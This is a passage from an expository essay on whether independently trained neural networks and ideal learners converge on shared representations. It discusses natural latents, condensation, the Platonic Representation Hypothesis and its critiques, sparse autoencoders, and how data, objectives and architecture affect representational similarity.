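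Cifuentes shows that two machines can have the same interface but be very different inside. Both machines print a dollar sign first, and then print either 0 for ever or 1 for ever, with equal probability. The first machine tosses one coin as it prints the dollar sign and then prints the result for ever. The second tosses two coins, and the next action determines which result it prints. Since both coins are fair, nobody could distinguish the machines by their outputs. But when the second machine's coins differ, its next digit depends on the action, and no state of the first machine is like that. Matching this state to any state of the first machine is therefore completely wrong for one of the two actions. Cifuentes proves that the many machines with this interface have no common simplest form, even if we allow any error below 1.

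Two learners who modelled the system in these two ways would predict it equally well. They would disagree only about whether a different action would have changed the result, and they could never settle this by watching. Their disagreement is consistent with Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, because the repeated digit is a natural latent over the system's later outputs, and both models determine it once the first digit has appeared. The models differ in how they describe the moment before the first digit appears.

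Cifuentes gets positive results for two narrower kinds of machine. The first is the predictive machine, whose states contain only the information about the future that an outsider could learn from past actions and outputs. Neither coin machine is predictive, because each tosses its coins before printing a digit. The smallest predictive machine with the same interface as the coin machines has four states, for "not started", "undecided", "printing 0" and "printing 1". Every other predictive machine with this interface reduces to it exactly.

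This result holds despite small differences in prediction only if the predictions are close after every possible history, however unlikely. Cifuentes constructs a series of interfaces that come arbitrarily close to a given one, but whose smallest predictive machines never match the original's with an error below one half, because the two systems behave very differently after certain unlikely histories. Someone comparing two weather models would hardly notice a disagreement about what follows a storm that happens once in ten thousand years, but the models would need different states to represent it. Learners with limited data are most likely to disagree about such rare cases, so the guarantee is weakest in the cases where we would need it.

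The second kind of machine is linear. Its state is a list of numbers, and each step replaces every number with a fixed weighted sum of the whole list. The smallest linear machine with a given interface is unique except for the choice of coordinates. If an interface needs only a finite list, and a second interface differs from it by at most a small amount ε, then the smallest linear machine for the second reduces to the smallest for the first with an error of at most 2Γε, where Γ depends only on the first interface. Larger linear machines have no such general limit, because the error of first reducing them to the smallest machine can grow without bound.

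Cifuentes thinks these results give some support to the idea that neural networks develop similar representations, provided that the networks contain machines of these kinds. Other researchers have found signs of predictive states in Transformers. Cifuentes considers the linear kind more natural for networks, though he says that no experiment has yet found linear machines inside modern networks. If networks do contain them, a linear map should translate between the representations of networks trained on similar data. Experiments that compare networks can test this.

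### Sorting information by the questions it answers

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem treats everything that two parts share as a single latent variable. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation divides shared information into smaller pieces according to what each piece is for. Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory with an information desk where clerks look up answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. Together, the notebooks must contain everything needed for the answers. As *Elementary condensation* (2026) points out, a note that the topic is animals isn't enough to tell whether the word was "cat" or "dog". The only quantity to minimize is the total length of the notebooks the clerk fetches.

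Suppose a question about fluids and a question about animal populations each take 100 pages to answer, and both answers include the same 30-page explanation of differential equations.

| Arrangement | Fluids | Populations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook for everything | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| Two separate notebooks | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| A shared notebook and two shorter ones | 100 | 100 | 170 |

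The last arrangement is best for every visitor, and it makes differential equations a separate concept. A compressed file would be as short as the single notebook, but *Condensation and relevance* (2026) explains that condensation is meant to let people answer typical questions by looking at a small part of the information.

Eisenstat calls an arrangement of answers in notebooks perfect if no visitor ever has to take more information than the answers contain. He proves that if two people each arrange the same answers almost perfectly, their sets of latent variables approximately correspond, so they can translate between them. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) calls this "the objectivity theorem". Natural latents are a special case, in which one notebook tagged with every part of the system holds the natural latent, and each part has its own notebook for whatever is peculiar to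 it. However, condensation separates information only by the questions it bears on, so it will put a gear's speed and temperature in the same notebook if both bear on every question.

According to Demski, Eisenstat thinks that Wentworth's theory is too objective, because it suggests that there is one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat wants to explain what different learners have in common without assuming that there is. Demski replies that the mathematics of condensation still singles out one correct set of latent variables under the right conditions, apart from relabelling. But that set is correct relative to a list of questions, and Demski notes that dividing our observations into variables already imposes a conceptual scheme on them. So condensation, like Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, gives learners who already agree on some things a reason to agree on more.

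Demski also criticises the theory for ignoring how much computation is needed, and finds the rule about fetching every tagged notebook artificial. If visitors asked only one question at a time, we could write a separate notebook for each answer and would have no reason to put common material in a notebook of its own. And some data can't be condensed perfectly. For example, visitors might ask how the first of two fair coins landed, how the second landed, and whether they match. Each answer is one bit, and any two answers determine the third, so all three contain only two bits. Yet no two answers have anything in common to put in a shared notebook. With one notebook for each question, a visitor who asks all three has to take three bits instead of two. If we drop the notebook about matching and answer that question from the other two, a visitor who asks only whether the coins match has to take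 two bits instead of one.

### Real patterns with no natural latent

The question about matching coins is another case of parity, which shows that a pattern can be real without any guarantee that another learner's concepts will capture it. The parity rule in the list of nine-digit strings is a real pattern because it both shortens the list and predicts new strings. Whether it gives us a natural latent depends on how we divide the string. If the parts are the first eight digits and the ninth, the natural latent is the parity of the eight. If the parts are the first four digits and the other five, it is the parity of the first four, which we can also work out from the other five. If each digit is its own part, there is no natural latent. Any two digits are independent, so only a constant can be worked out from each digit alone, and a constant can't explain why the ninth digit always fits the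 other eight.

Numbers raise a similar problem outside artificial data. A reader of Chan and colleagues' post pointed out that a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water on the floor are three objects, but nobody could recover "three" from any one of them. We could instead look for what many groups of three have in common, but the objects in those groups may have nothing to do with each other. Yet counting is among the most useful and widely shared concepts people have. So redundancy across the parts of a system can't be the only reason learners converge.

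That guarantee doesn't cover the sex difference in retinal photographs either. The network saw the whole retina in the London photographs, but its answers still left about 0.75 of the one bit of uncertainty about the patient's sex. If no observer could do much better, then one part of the photograph, such as a few blood vessels, would leave at least about as much uncertainty. The patient's sex is therefore far from redundant across the parts, and a learner could explain almost everything that connects them without a concept that corresponds to sex. This fits with ophthalmologists' long failure to notice the difference.

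The result changes if we divide up the patient's body instead of the photograph. Almost every cell with a nucleus contains the same chromosomes, so almost any one of them would reveal the patient's chromosomal sex. By the theorem, any learner that fully explained why a person's cells resemble each other would have a latent variable that determined that person's chromosomal sex, even if the learner had never seen a retina.

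## How similar are the representations of independently trained networks?

The theorems about natural latents apply to ideal learners, so we need experiments to find out how much actual learners have in common. Neural networks are good subjects because we can read every number in their representations. But we can't compare the numbers directly. One network may encode a photograph of a cat as 768 numbers and another as 4,096. Even if two networks have the same architecture and training data but start from different random weights, the twelfth number in one usually doesn't correspond to the twelfth in the other.

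Researchers therefore compare the relations between each network's representations of different inputs. If one network represents a cat and a dog similarly and a bus very differently, we can check whether the other network does the same. We can also compare a network trained only on images with one trained only on text by giving the first photographs and the second their captions.

### Two measures of similarity

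Suppose two networks each represent five inputs by a single number.

| | Cat | Dog | Wolf | Car | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 11 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 11 |

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the share of each input's k nearest neighbours that the two networks have in common, averaged over all inputs. The dog's nearest neighbour is the wolf in network A and the cat in network B, but the other four inputs have the same nearest neighbour in both, so the score for k = 1 is 4/5 = 0.8. With k = 2, all five pairs of lists match and the score is 1. A larger k makes the comparison coarser. For n inputs, two unrelated networks score k/(n − 1) on average, which here is 0.25 for k = 1 and 0.5 for k = 2.

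Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses the similarities between all pairs of inputs. We first shift each network's representations so that they average zero. Then we make a table K for one network and a table L for the other. The entry for inputs i and j is the product of their representations, or the sum of the products if each representation is a list of numbers. The score is

CKA(K, L) = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

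with each sum taken over all pairs. It is 1 if the tables are the same apart from a constant factor, and 0 if they have nothing in common. In the example it is 0.97. Most of that comes from the broad split between animals and vehicles, and whether the dog is closer to the cat or the wolf hardly affects it.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Convergence is an increase in similarity between the representations of separately trained learners. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their training task and whether they learn from images or text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. The hypothesis treats images and text as similarly partial records of the same world.

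Their first test compared 78 vision networks with different architectures, training tasks and data. They gave each network the same 1,000 photographs of places and measured how much each photograph's ten nearest neighbours overlapped between networks. They also counted how many of 19 classification tasks each network could solve, where solving a task meant scoring at least 80% as well as the best network. Networks that solved many tasks had more similar representations than networks that solved few.

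The second test used 1,024 photographs from Wikipedia and their captions. Huh and colleagues compared every layer of a vision network with every layer of a language model and kept the highest score. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision networks. The highest score was only 0.16, meaning that the most similar networks shared on average 1.6 of ten neighbours, compared with 0.1 for unrelated networks. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

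Lenc and Vedaldi joined the first layers of one vision network to the last layers of another through a simple trained connection, and the combined network still worked well, although the two had been trained on different collections of photographs. Early layers were easier to exchange than later ones. Language models trained only on text also represent the distances between colours much as people perceive them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists common representations among the regularities that such a theory should explain.

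The result depends on the choice of measure. With CKA, Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend, even among networks of the same kind. They preferred nearest neighbours partly because the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. This is reasonable, but their main evidence therefore concerns only which inputs are closest together, while their hypothesis is about representations as a whole.

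### Scores that grow with the network

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can also score higher for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. One reason is width, which is how many numbers each representation contains. Long lists of random numbers are all about equally dissimilar, so a table of their similarities has large entries where an input is compared with itself and small ones elsewhere. Any two such tables look alike. If two networks represent each of n inputs with d random numbers, their CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.2 when d is 256, 0.5 when d is 1,024 and 0.89 when d is 8,192. The inflation is smaller in real networks, whose numbers vary together more than random ones do. Neighbour overlap largely avoids the problem, because its chance level depends only on k and n.

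Deeper networks can also score higher because they have more pairs of layers to compare. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304. The highest score from a larger set tends to be higher, even if all the scores are due to chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling the captions, so that each photograph is paired with a caption chosen at random, and repeating the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles they find the threshold τ that chance exceeds only 5% of the time. If s is the original score, the calibrated score is

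(s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

A score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, while a score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 only falls to 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language networks, using Huh and colleagues' photographs and captions. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85, but the distances to those neighbours did not match across networks. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge only on which inputs are close to which, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

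But calibration may remove too much. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that the threshold for CKA follows whichever pair of layers has the highest chance score, which need not be the pair with the highest actual score. If that chance score rises faster with model size than the actual score does, calibration can reverse a trend. They tested this in four families of language models. The table gives the correlation between a model's size rank and its rank by CKA with vision networks, so 1 means larger models always scored higher.

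| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they compared layers chosen in advance, either halfway through each network or at the end, the trend kept its direction after calibration in all four families. They therefore leave open whether networks converge in their overall arrangement of inputs. Two of the families have only three sizes each, so their trends are weak evidence either way.

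Neighbour overlap has its own weakness, because its results can depend on how extreme values in the representations are handled. Huh and colleagues cut off these values before comparing the representations. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step for the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the trend in neighbour overlap went from 0.84 to −0.92. The claim that larger networks are more alike therefore depends on technical choices with no obvious connection to reality.

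### Neighbours in larger collections

In a collection of 1,024 photographs, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. A vision network and a language model will then agree on it, however differently they represent cars. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how they can disagree in a larger collection, where the vision network finds a car in the same pose and the language model finds a caption that mentions the same model of car.

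They kept the 1,024 photographs as queries but searched for neighbours in collections of up to 15 million captioned images. The table shows the overlap between a vision network and a language model.

| Collection | Nearest neighbour | Ten nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million | 0.001 | 0.008 |

In the larger collections, pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62. The overlap between vision and language also held steady when k grew with the collection so that each list contained the nearest 1%. But 1% of 15 million is 150,000 images, which is more like a broad category than a set of close neighbours. Ten neighbours among 1,024 is also about 1%, so Huh and colleagues had been measuring agreement at this coarse level.

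Shi and colleagues reply that the fall in overlap is at least partly an effect of scale, since the ten nearest neighbours in a larger collection are closer to the query. Their own experiments used collections of 256 to 16,384 images. Each doubling reduced the overlap by about a third for a vision network paired with a language network, by 14% for two vision networks, and by about 1% for two language models that differed only in their random starting point. So a larger collection tests agreement at a finer scale, and some pairs of networks still agree at that scale, but vision and language networks mostly don't.

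Koepke and colleagues also used 55 language models, including recent ones, to check whether the trend had continued. Newer models partly followed it when ability was measured by how well a model predicts ordinary text, but not when it was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge. Their scores on those tests had improved, but their overlap with vision networks had levelled off.

### Relations and distances

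Neighbour overlap and CKA, which Gröger and colleagues contrast, differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA covers all the inputs and uses the sizes of their similarities. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, tried to separate these differences by adding a measure that covers all the inputs but ignores exact distances. For each network, they link all the inputs into a tree with the smallest total length, then count the links the two trees share. In the toy example, both networks give the same tree, which links cat to dog, dog to wolf, wolf to car and car to bus. The tree overlap is therefore 1, although the dog has a different nearest neighbour in each network.

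They used the same 204 pairs of networks. After calibration, all the pairs had more tree overlap than chance would give, and it generally rose with the size of the networks, as neighbour overlap did. You and colleagues then reduced the weight of each shared link or neighbour if the two networks gave it different distances. If the distances are a and b, each scaled to the typical distances in its network, the weight is

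exp(−|log a − log b| / t)

where a smaller t makes the test stricter. When one distance is 10% longer than the other, the weight is 0.91 for t = 1 and 0.39 for t = 0.1. The table shows how much of the original score remained on average.

| t | Neighbours | Tree links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 35% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The last row is less striking than it looks, because at t = 0.01 a link whose lengths differ by 3% counts as only a twentieth of a match. The trend with size is better evidence, and it also weakened as the test became stricter. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those inputs are.

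The global half of this conclusion is doubtful. A shortest tree always links every input to its nearest neighbour, which accounts for three of the four links in the toy example. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of those shared by vision and language networks. The remaining links, which join separate groups, overlapped more than chance would predict in at least 93% of pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this overlap grew with size.

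They suggest that the studies disagree partly because their tests differ in strength. One test is stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes the first also passes the second. Two networks that agree on all distances must agree on their order from shortest to longest, and if they agree on that order, they agree on every input's neighbours and on the tree. But networks can agree on the tree and not on the neighbours, as in the toy example, or on the neighbours and not on the tree. Shi and colleagues call the resulting arrangement a lattice. The idealised form of Huh and colleagues' hypothesis is at the top, with agreement on all distances. Their evidence is about neighbours, near the bottom, so it could be sound and still leave most of the hypothesis untested.

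Two networks might put all distances in the same order but stretch them by different amounts. Shi and colleagues tested this for vision and language networks by looking for a rule that converted one network's distances into the other's without changing their order. The best such rule explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch than a straight-line formula did. So the networks differ in which things are closer together, not just in scale.

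### What images and text have in common

Koepke and colleagues measured this disagreement using photographs from ImageNet, which are labelled by category. For each pair of networks, they ranked the distances between photographs in each network and correlated the two rankings. Pairs of vision networks scored about 0.82 if they came from different families and about 0.95 if they came from the same family. Pairs of a vision network and a language network scored 51 to 58% as high as pairs of vision networks. On CKA, which mostly reflects the broadest differences between inputs, they scored 83 to 92% as high.

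Vision and language networks agree more about categories than about individual items. When Koepke and colleagues replaced the items in each category with their average, the correlation between vision and language networks was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision networks. A network trained on photographs and one trained on text will therefore largely agree on how similar dogs are to wolves and to buses. They also share some finer structure. Within a single category, their similarity rankings agree 77 to 85% as well as those of two vision networks do, although they rarely pick the same closest match out of millions.

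This partly fits the theorem about natural latents. If we treat a photograph and its caption as two parts of a system, a natural latent must be recoverable from either one. Both reveal that there is a car, but perhaps only the photograph reveals its pose, so the theorem gives us reason to expect the two kinds of network to share the category but not the pose. Missing information can't be the whole explanation, though. Koepke and colleagues wrote captions of up to 500 words for the ImageNet photographs, and agreement stopped improving at between 100 and 250 words. Language models agreed closely with each other on the order within categories, scoring 0.94 to 0.98, so they represent fine detail consistently but arrange it differently from vision networks.

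### Networks that have learned nothing

If convergence is a result of learning about the world, untrained networks should be less alike than trained ones. Huh and colleagues could not compare untrained networks with each other because only one of their 78 vision networks was untrained. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, did so with 14 language models, using 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between versions with random weights. The overlap of the five nearest neighbours was also lower for the trained models, at 0.435 compared with 0.592.

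These scores are uncalibrated, so width may have inflated the CKA figures, but it can't explain the neighbour overlap, whose chance level here is about 0.006. Usama and Chang attribute the similarity of untrained models to their shared architecture, but their shared input probably matters too. Any network that reads these questions, even an untrained one, tends to give similar representations to those that share most of their words. Shuffling doesn't correct for this, because it shows what two networks would score if their inputs were unrelated, not what they would score if they had learned nothing. The problem is smaller for comparisons between photographs and captions, since a picture and a sentence share no surface features.

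Usama and Chang also split each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model's answer would be right. The average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. Some of this drop is expected because the last layers prepare output in each model's own vocabulary. But the drop suggests that language models are more similar in how they process a question than in how they produce an answer.

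Similarity was not a sign of success either. The average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved and 0.830 on those that at least 10 solved, though the opposite was true in mathematics.

### Tools for reading off a network's concepts

Similarity scores don't identify the concepts two networks share. To find them, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that learns to rebuild each representation from a few entries in a large dictionary of features, such as "percent signs". The dictionary is an attempt to list the ontology of the network being studied.

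A sparse autoencoder is also a learner, with its own inductive bias. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of them on the same language model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random initialization. They matched the features of the two dictionaries one-to-one to maximize total similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its match was close enough. For a small language model and a dictionary of about 32,000 features, 42% were shared. For a larger model and a dictionary of 131,000 features, 30% were.

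The share of features found in only one dictionary fell slowly as more dictionaries were trained. With nine trained on the small model, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. An older design of sparse autoencoder was more consistent, and earlier studies that used it with smaller dictionaries had found more than 90% of features shared.

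Many of the features that only one dictionary contained were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated names of countries in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted well which passages would activate it. Its closest match in the other dictionary responded to single characters or short groups of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up a network's representations rather than a complete list of the features the network uses. But a feature missing from one dictionary can still be real, because two dictionaries can both capture real patterns in the same data, as Jones's and Brown's interpretations of Ella do. We therefore can't treat a feature's absence from one dictionary as evidence that the network lacks the concept.

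Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, obtained a more favourable result with the same kind of tool. They trained sparse autoencoders on many different networks and found that similarity scores were typically higher when they compared the networks' features instead of their original representations. They suggest that networks agree on which attributes each thing has, but differ in how strongly they weight the attributes and how they encode them. In a separate test, language models agreed better on common words than on rare ones, as we would expect if limited data adds noise to the representations.

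These two results are compatible. Bangachev and colleagues asked whether the features place the same inputs close together, while Paulo and Belrose asked whether the features themselves match one by one. One dictionary might have a single feature for dogs and another might have separate features for large and small dogs, yet both could put a terrier closer to a spaniel than to a bus.

The design of a tool also limits the kinds of concept it can find. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), which draws on Hindupur and colleagues' *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), standard sparse autoencoders assume that a concept is a direction, which an input can have more or less of. Suppose a network arranges hues in a circle, from red through yellow, green and blue back to red. A standard sparse autoencoder can capture the circle only with a group of directions that together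 span its plane, and none of those directions need correspond to a hue. A tool that treats concepts as points would instead find particular hues on the circle, such as orange and turquoise. Both tools could describe the network's representations accurately, but someone who inferred its colour concepts from their outputs would get a different ontology from each.

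## Does convergence come from the world or from shared data, objectives and human choices?

Separately trained networks roughly agree on which inputs are alike. They may have found the same structure in the world. But many of them also learned from overlapping data, with similar objectives and architectures, and people chose what to photograph, how to describe it, which categories to use as labels and which network designs to develop. Two networks might both represent cats and sofas as closely related because cats spend a lot of time on sofas, or only because people like to photograph them there and both networks learned from those photographs.

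### Three pressures towards a common representation

Huh and colleagues, who proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, give three reasons to expect networks' representations to become more alike as the networks grow. One is that fewer representations work for hard goals than for easy ones. Many are good enough for telling cats from buses, but fewer also work for telling cats from dogs, judging how far away a cat is and predicting where it will jump. Each further task or training example rules out more representations, so networks that learn many tasks have fewer ways to differ.

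Another reason for convergence is capacity. If some kind of training has a best representation, a small network may be unable to express it, and two small networks may settle on different substitutes. Two large networks are more likely to come close to the best one, and therefore to each other. But a large network can also fit the same data in many needlessly complicated ways, so Huh and colleagues add that networks tend to find simple fits, and that this tendency gets stronger with size.

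These pressures could make networks converge on a representation without making it accurate. Two large networks trained on the same misleading photographs would both tend towards the simplest representation that fit those photographs.

Huh and colleagues also work out what the common representation would be in an idealised world. Their world is a series of events, and each kind of sensor records every event in its own one-to-one code, so a picture and a sentence can stand for the same event without losing anything. A learner receives pairs of observations and learns to distinguish pairs from nearby moments from pairs that have nothing to do with each other. The best such learner gives observations a and b the similarity

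log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

apart from a constant. Here P(a) and P(b) are how often each occurs, and P(a, b) is how often they occur close together.

For example, suppose a cat is present at 10% of moments, a sofa at 10%, and both at 4%. If they were unrelated, we would expect both at 1%, so the ratio is 4 and the similarity is 2 bits. A network that learns from pictures of these moments and one that learns from descriptions of them will both arrive at 2 bits, because the cat and sofa occur together equally often in both. But suppose people are more likely to take a photograph when the cat is on the sofa, so that both appear in 8% of photographs while each still appears in 10%. A network that learns from the photographs and one that learns from their captions will now both arrive at 3 bits. They still agree exactly, but the value they agree on partly reflects when people choose to take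 photographs.

The proof also requires one-to-one codes, which real sensors don't provide. Huh and colleagues concede that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that it is hard to see how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that the hypothesis should apply in full only when the signals carry enough information and the networks are large enough. Otherwise, the information the signals share would limit how similar the representations can become.

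### How much is agreement worth?

Agreement between two networks is evidence of a common structure only if they would probably have disagreed without one. Suppose two networks will agree about some feature with probability 0.9 if it belongs to the structure of the world, and with probability 0.1 if it doesn't. Their agreement then favours the common structure by nine to one. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely beforehand should now be 90% confident that the feature belongs to the structure of the world.

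Now suppose both networks learned from the same photographs, so they would agree with probability 0.8 even if the feature were an accident of those photographs. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, and the person who started out undecided should be only 53% confident.

Adding more networks provides little extra evidence if they all share the same data. If a third network learned independently and also agreed, with the same probabilities as before, the ratio would rise from 9 to 81. But if it learned from the same photographs as the first two, it would almost certainly agree whether or not the feature is real, and the ratio would stay near 1.1. The agreement of Huh and colleagues' 78 vision networks is therefore worth much less than 78 separate pieces of evidence.

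Shared data are still data about the world, so a realist need not treat them as a rival explanation for convergence. Two astronomers who study the same photograph of the sky will agree about the stars, and they will be right. But they will also agree about a speck of dust on the lens, so they can't use their agreement to tell the dust from the stars. They need to triangulate by comparing the photograph with one from another telescope.

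The figure of 0.8 is only an illustration. To find out what networks would agree on anyway, we need experiments that change one possible cause and keep the others fixed.

### Changing the training images

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of training images. They trained the same network design from scratch on three sets of ten million images. The first set combined public Instagram posts, street views and ImageNet, the second contained satellite images, and the third contained microscope images of cells. The networks learned without labels, so human categories did not enter the training directly.

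The researchers then compared each network with recordings of people's brain activity while they viewed photographs. They fitted a linear formula to predict the brain activity from the network's internal numbers, and measured how well the predictions matched the recordings. They also checked whether each network's early layers matched the brain areas and moments that come early in visual processing. All three networks became more like the brain during training, but the one trained on everyday photographs ended up closest on every measure.

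The training images therefore matter, but they are not the only cause of the similarity. The networks trained on satellite and cell images partly matched the early visual areas. Raugel and colleagues suggest that low-level statistics common to all three kinds of image are enough to produce the early representations. Network size also had a small effect. Among networks trained on all 1.7 billion everyday images, increasing the number of parameters from 21 million to 1.1 billion raised the average correlation with brain activity from 0.096 to 0.107.

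The test favoured one of the three networks, because the people in the scanner were also looking at everyday scenes and objects. The study compares networks with brains, not with each other, so it doesn't show whether the satellite network and the cell network would arrange a new set of images in the same way.

Studies of language models and brains give similarly mixed evidence about model size. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 brain-scan studies and finds that larger and more capable models generally resemble brains more. But when one of the studies corrected for larger models having more numbers from which to predict brain activity, the advantage of size shrank or even reversed. Another found that models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might encounter, matched brains almost as well as models trained on billions.

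### Changing the objective

Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, measured how similar each pair of 64 vision networks was on each of 23 image collections. They then tested whether the pairs most alike on one collection, such as pictures of flowers, were also most alike on another, such as tissue slides. The similarity scores from two collections had an average correlation of 0.76, so the pattern mostly carried over, but with many exceptions.

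The training objective made the clearest difference to how well similarities between networks carried over from one image collection to another. Networks trained on images alone kept the same relations to one another across collections. Networks trained on category labels were the least consistent, especially compared with those trained on images and captions. Architecture and size mattered less. The networks trained with captions were also the most similar to each other, whatever their architecture.

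Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions teach a network particular human categories, and the resulting features don't carry over well to images that those categories don't fit. If so, some of the similarity between networks comes from the categories people gave them. But the study can't fully separate the effect of the objective from that of the data, because it used existing networks in which the two are partly linked. For example, all the networks trained on the very largest collections had learned from captions, and all those trained on a larger version of ImageNet had learned from labels.

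Ciernik and colleagues' results also complicate the claim that capable networks are alike. On datasets of one kind of thing, networks that both performed well usually had similar representations. On ImageNet, which covers many kinds of thing, many pairs performed well without being similar. Ciernik and colleagues think varied photographs allow more than one good strategy, perhaps because the background also helps to identify what is in the picture. We would expect this from Huh and colleagues' argument about tasks if sorting ImageNet photographs is too easy to leave only one option. According to *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, it is still an open question which factor makes representations common to many vision networks.

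### Changing the architecture

The clearest evidence that different architectures can arrive at the same representation comes from artificial data. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks, LSTMs and Transformers on sequences from random processes they had defined, so they knew what a perfect predictor would have to track.

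A simple process of this kind starts by choosing one of two coins at random and then tosses it forever. The first coin lands heads 80% of the time and the second 20%. Before the first toss, an ideal observer gives each coin a probability of one half. After one head, the probability that the first coin was chosen is 0.8, so the next toss will be heads with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After two heads, the probability that the first coin was chosen is 0.94. Each possible history of tosses leads to a belief about which coin was chosen, and these beliefs are points on a line from certainty that it was the second coin to certainty that it was the first. With more complicated processes, the points form more complicated shapes.

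Riechers and colleagues found each process's characteristic shape in the activations of all three kinds of network, over a wide range of settings. Some of these processes would need infinitely many states in an ordinary description of this kind, but only a few numbers in the mathematics of quantum theory.

Here the structure of the data determined the representation, and the architecture hardly mattered. But the networks had converged on the process, not on the mechanism that produced it. As Riechers and colleagues point out, many different mechanisms can produce exactly the same process, and a network trained only on the data cannot distinguish them. The same limit applied to Cifuentes's two coin machines, which nobody could tell apart by their outputs. The sequences were also far simpler than photographs or text, and they did not reflect a photographer's choices.

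With language models, architecture seems to matter more. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) used four small models from different companies. Three read text from left to right, while the part of the fourth that the study examined reads in both directions at once. For several pairs of models, a small extra network learned to translate one model's representation of a question into the other's. On 20 new questions, the translation was closest to the right question 45 to 50% of the time for pairs of left-to-right models, but only 5% of the time, the same as chance, for the pair that included the fourth model.

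In a second, more demanding test, Cárdenas Piepereit inserted the translated representation into the receiving model while it was writing, then checked whether the resulting text was closer to the original question than to the 19 others. This worked in 7 of 30 trials for one pair of models, and in none of 30 when the inserted representation belonged to the wrong question. It never worked for the other two pairs, although their translations had done as well on the first test. Two models can therefore have similar representations that are not interchangeable.

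The study is small, and its one success rests on ten questions with three attempts each. The fourth model differed from the others in its training as well as in how it processes text, so we can't attribute its failure to architecture alone. The study also suggests that the text itself explains part of the similarity. The models often represented associated ideas as alike, but only one of the four did so reliably for pairs of near-synonyms. Cárdenas Piepereit takes this as a sign that the models share a record of which words tend to occur together rather than a deeper grasp of meaning.

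### Molecules, materials and galaxies

Human taste influences scientific data less than it influences photographs, so scientific data should show whether networks still converge when that influence is weaker. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some took the positions of atoms in space as input, others took written codes for molecules or proteins, and some were ordinary language models.

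The more accurately a model predicted the energies of materials, the more its representations resembled those of the most accurate model. Models that read molecules as written codes were more similar to models that used atomic positions than any vision network is known to be to a language network. Edamadaka and colleagues attribute this to the molecules chosen, which were small and varied little in shape, so the codes contained nearly all the information in the positions. Models of protein sequences and models of protein structures were nearly twice as similar as the best such pairs for small molecules. Convergence therefore doesn't depend on photographs and captions, and it is strongest where different inputs carry the same information, as the theory of natural latents would suggest.

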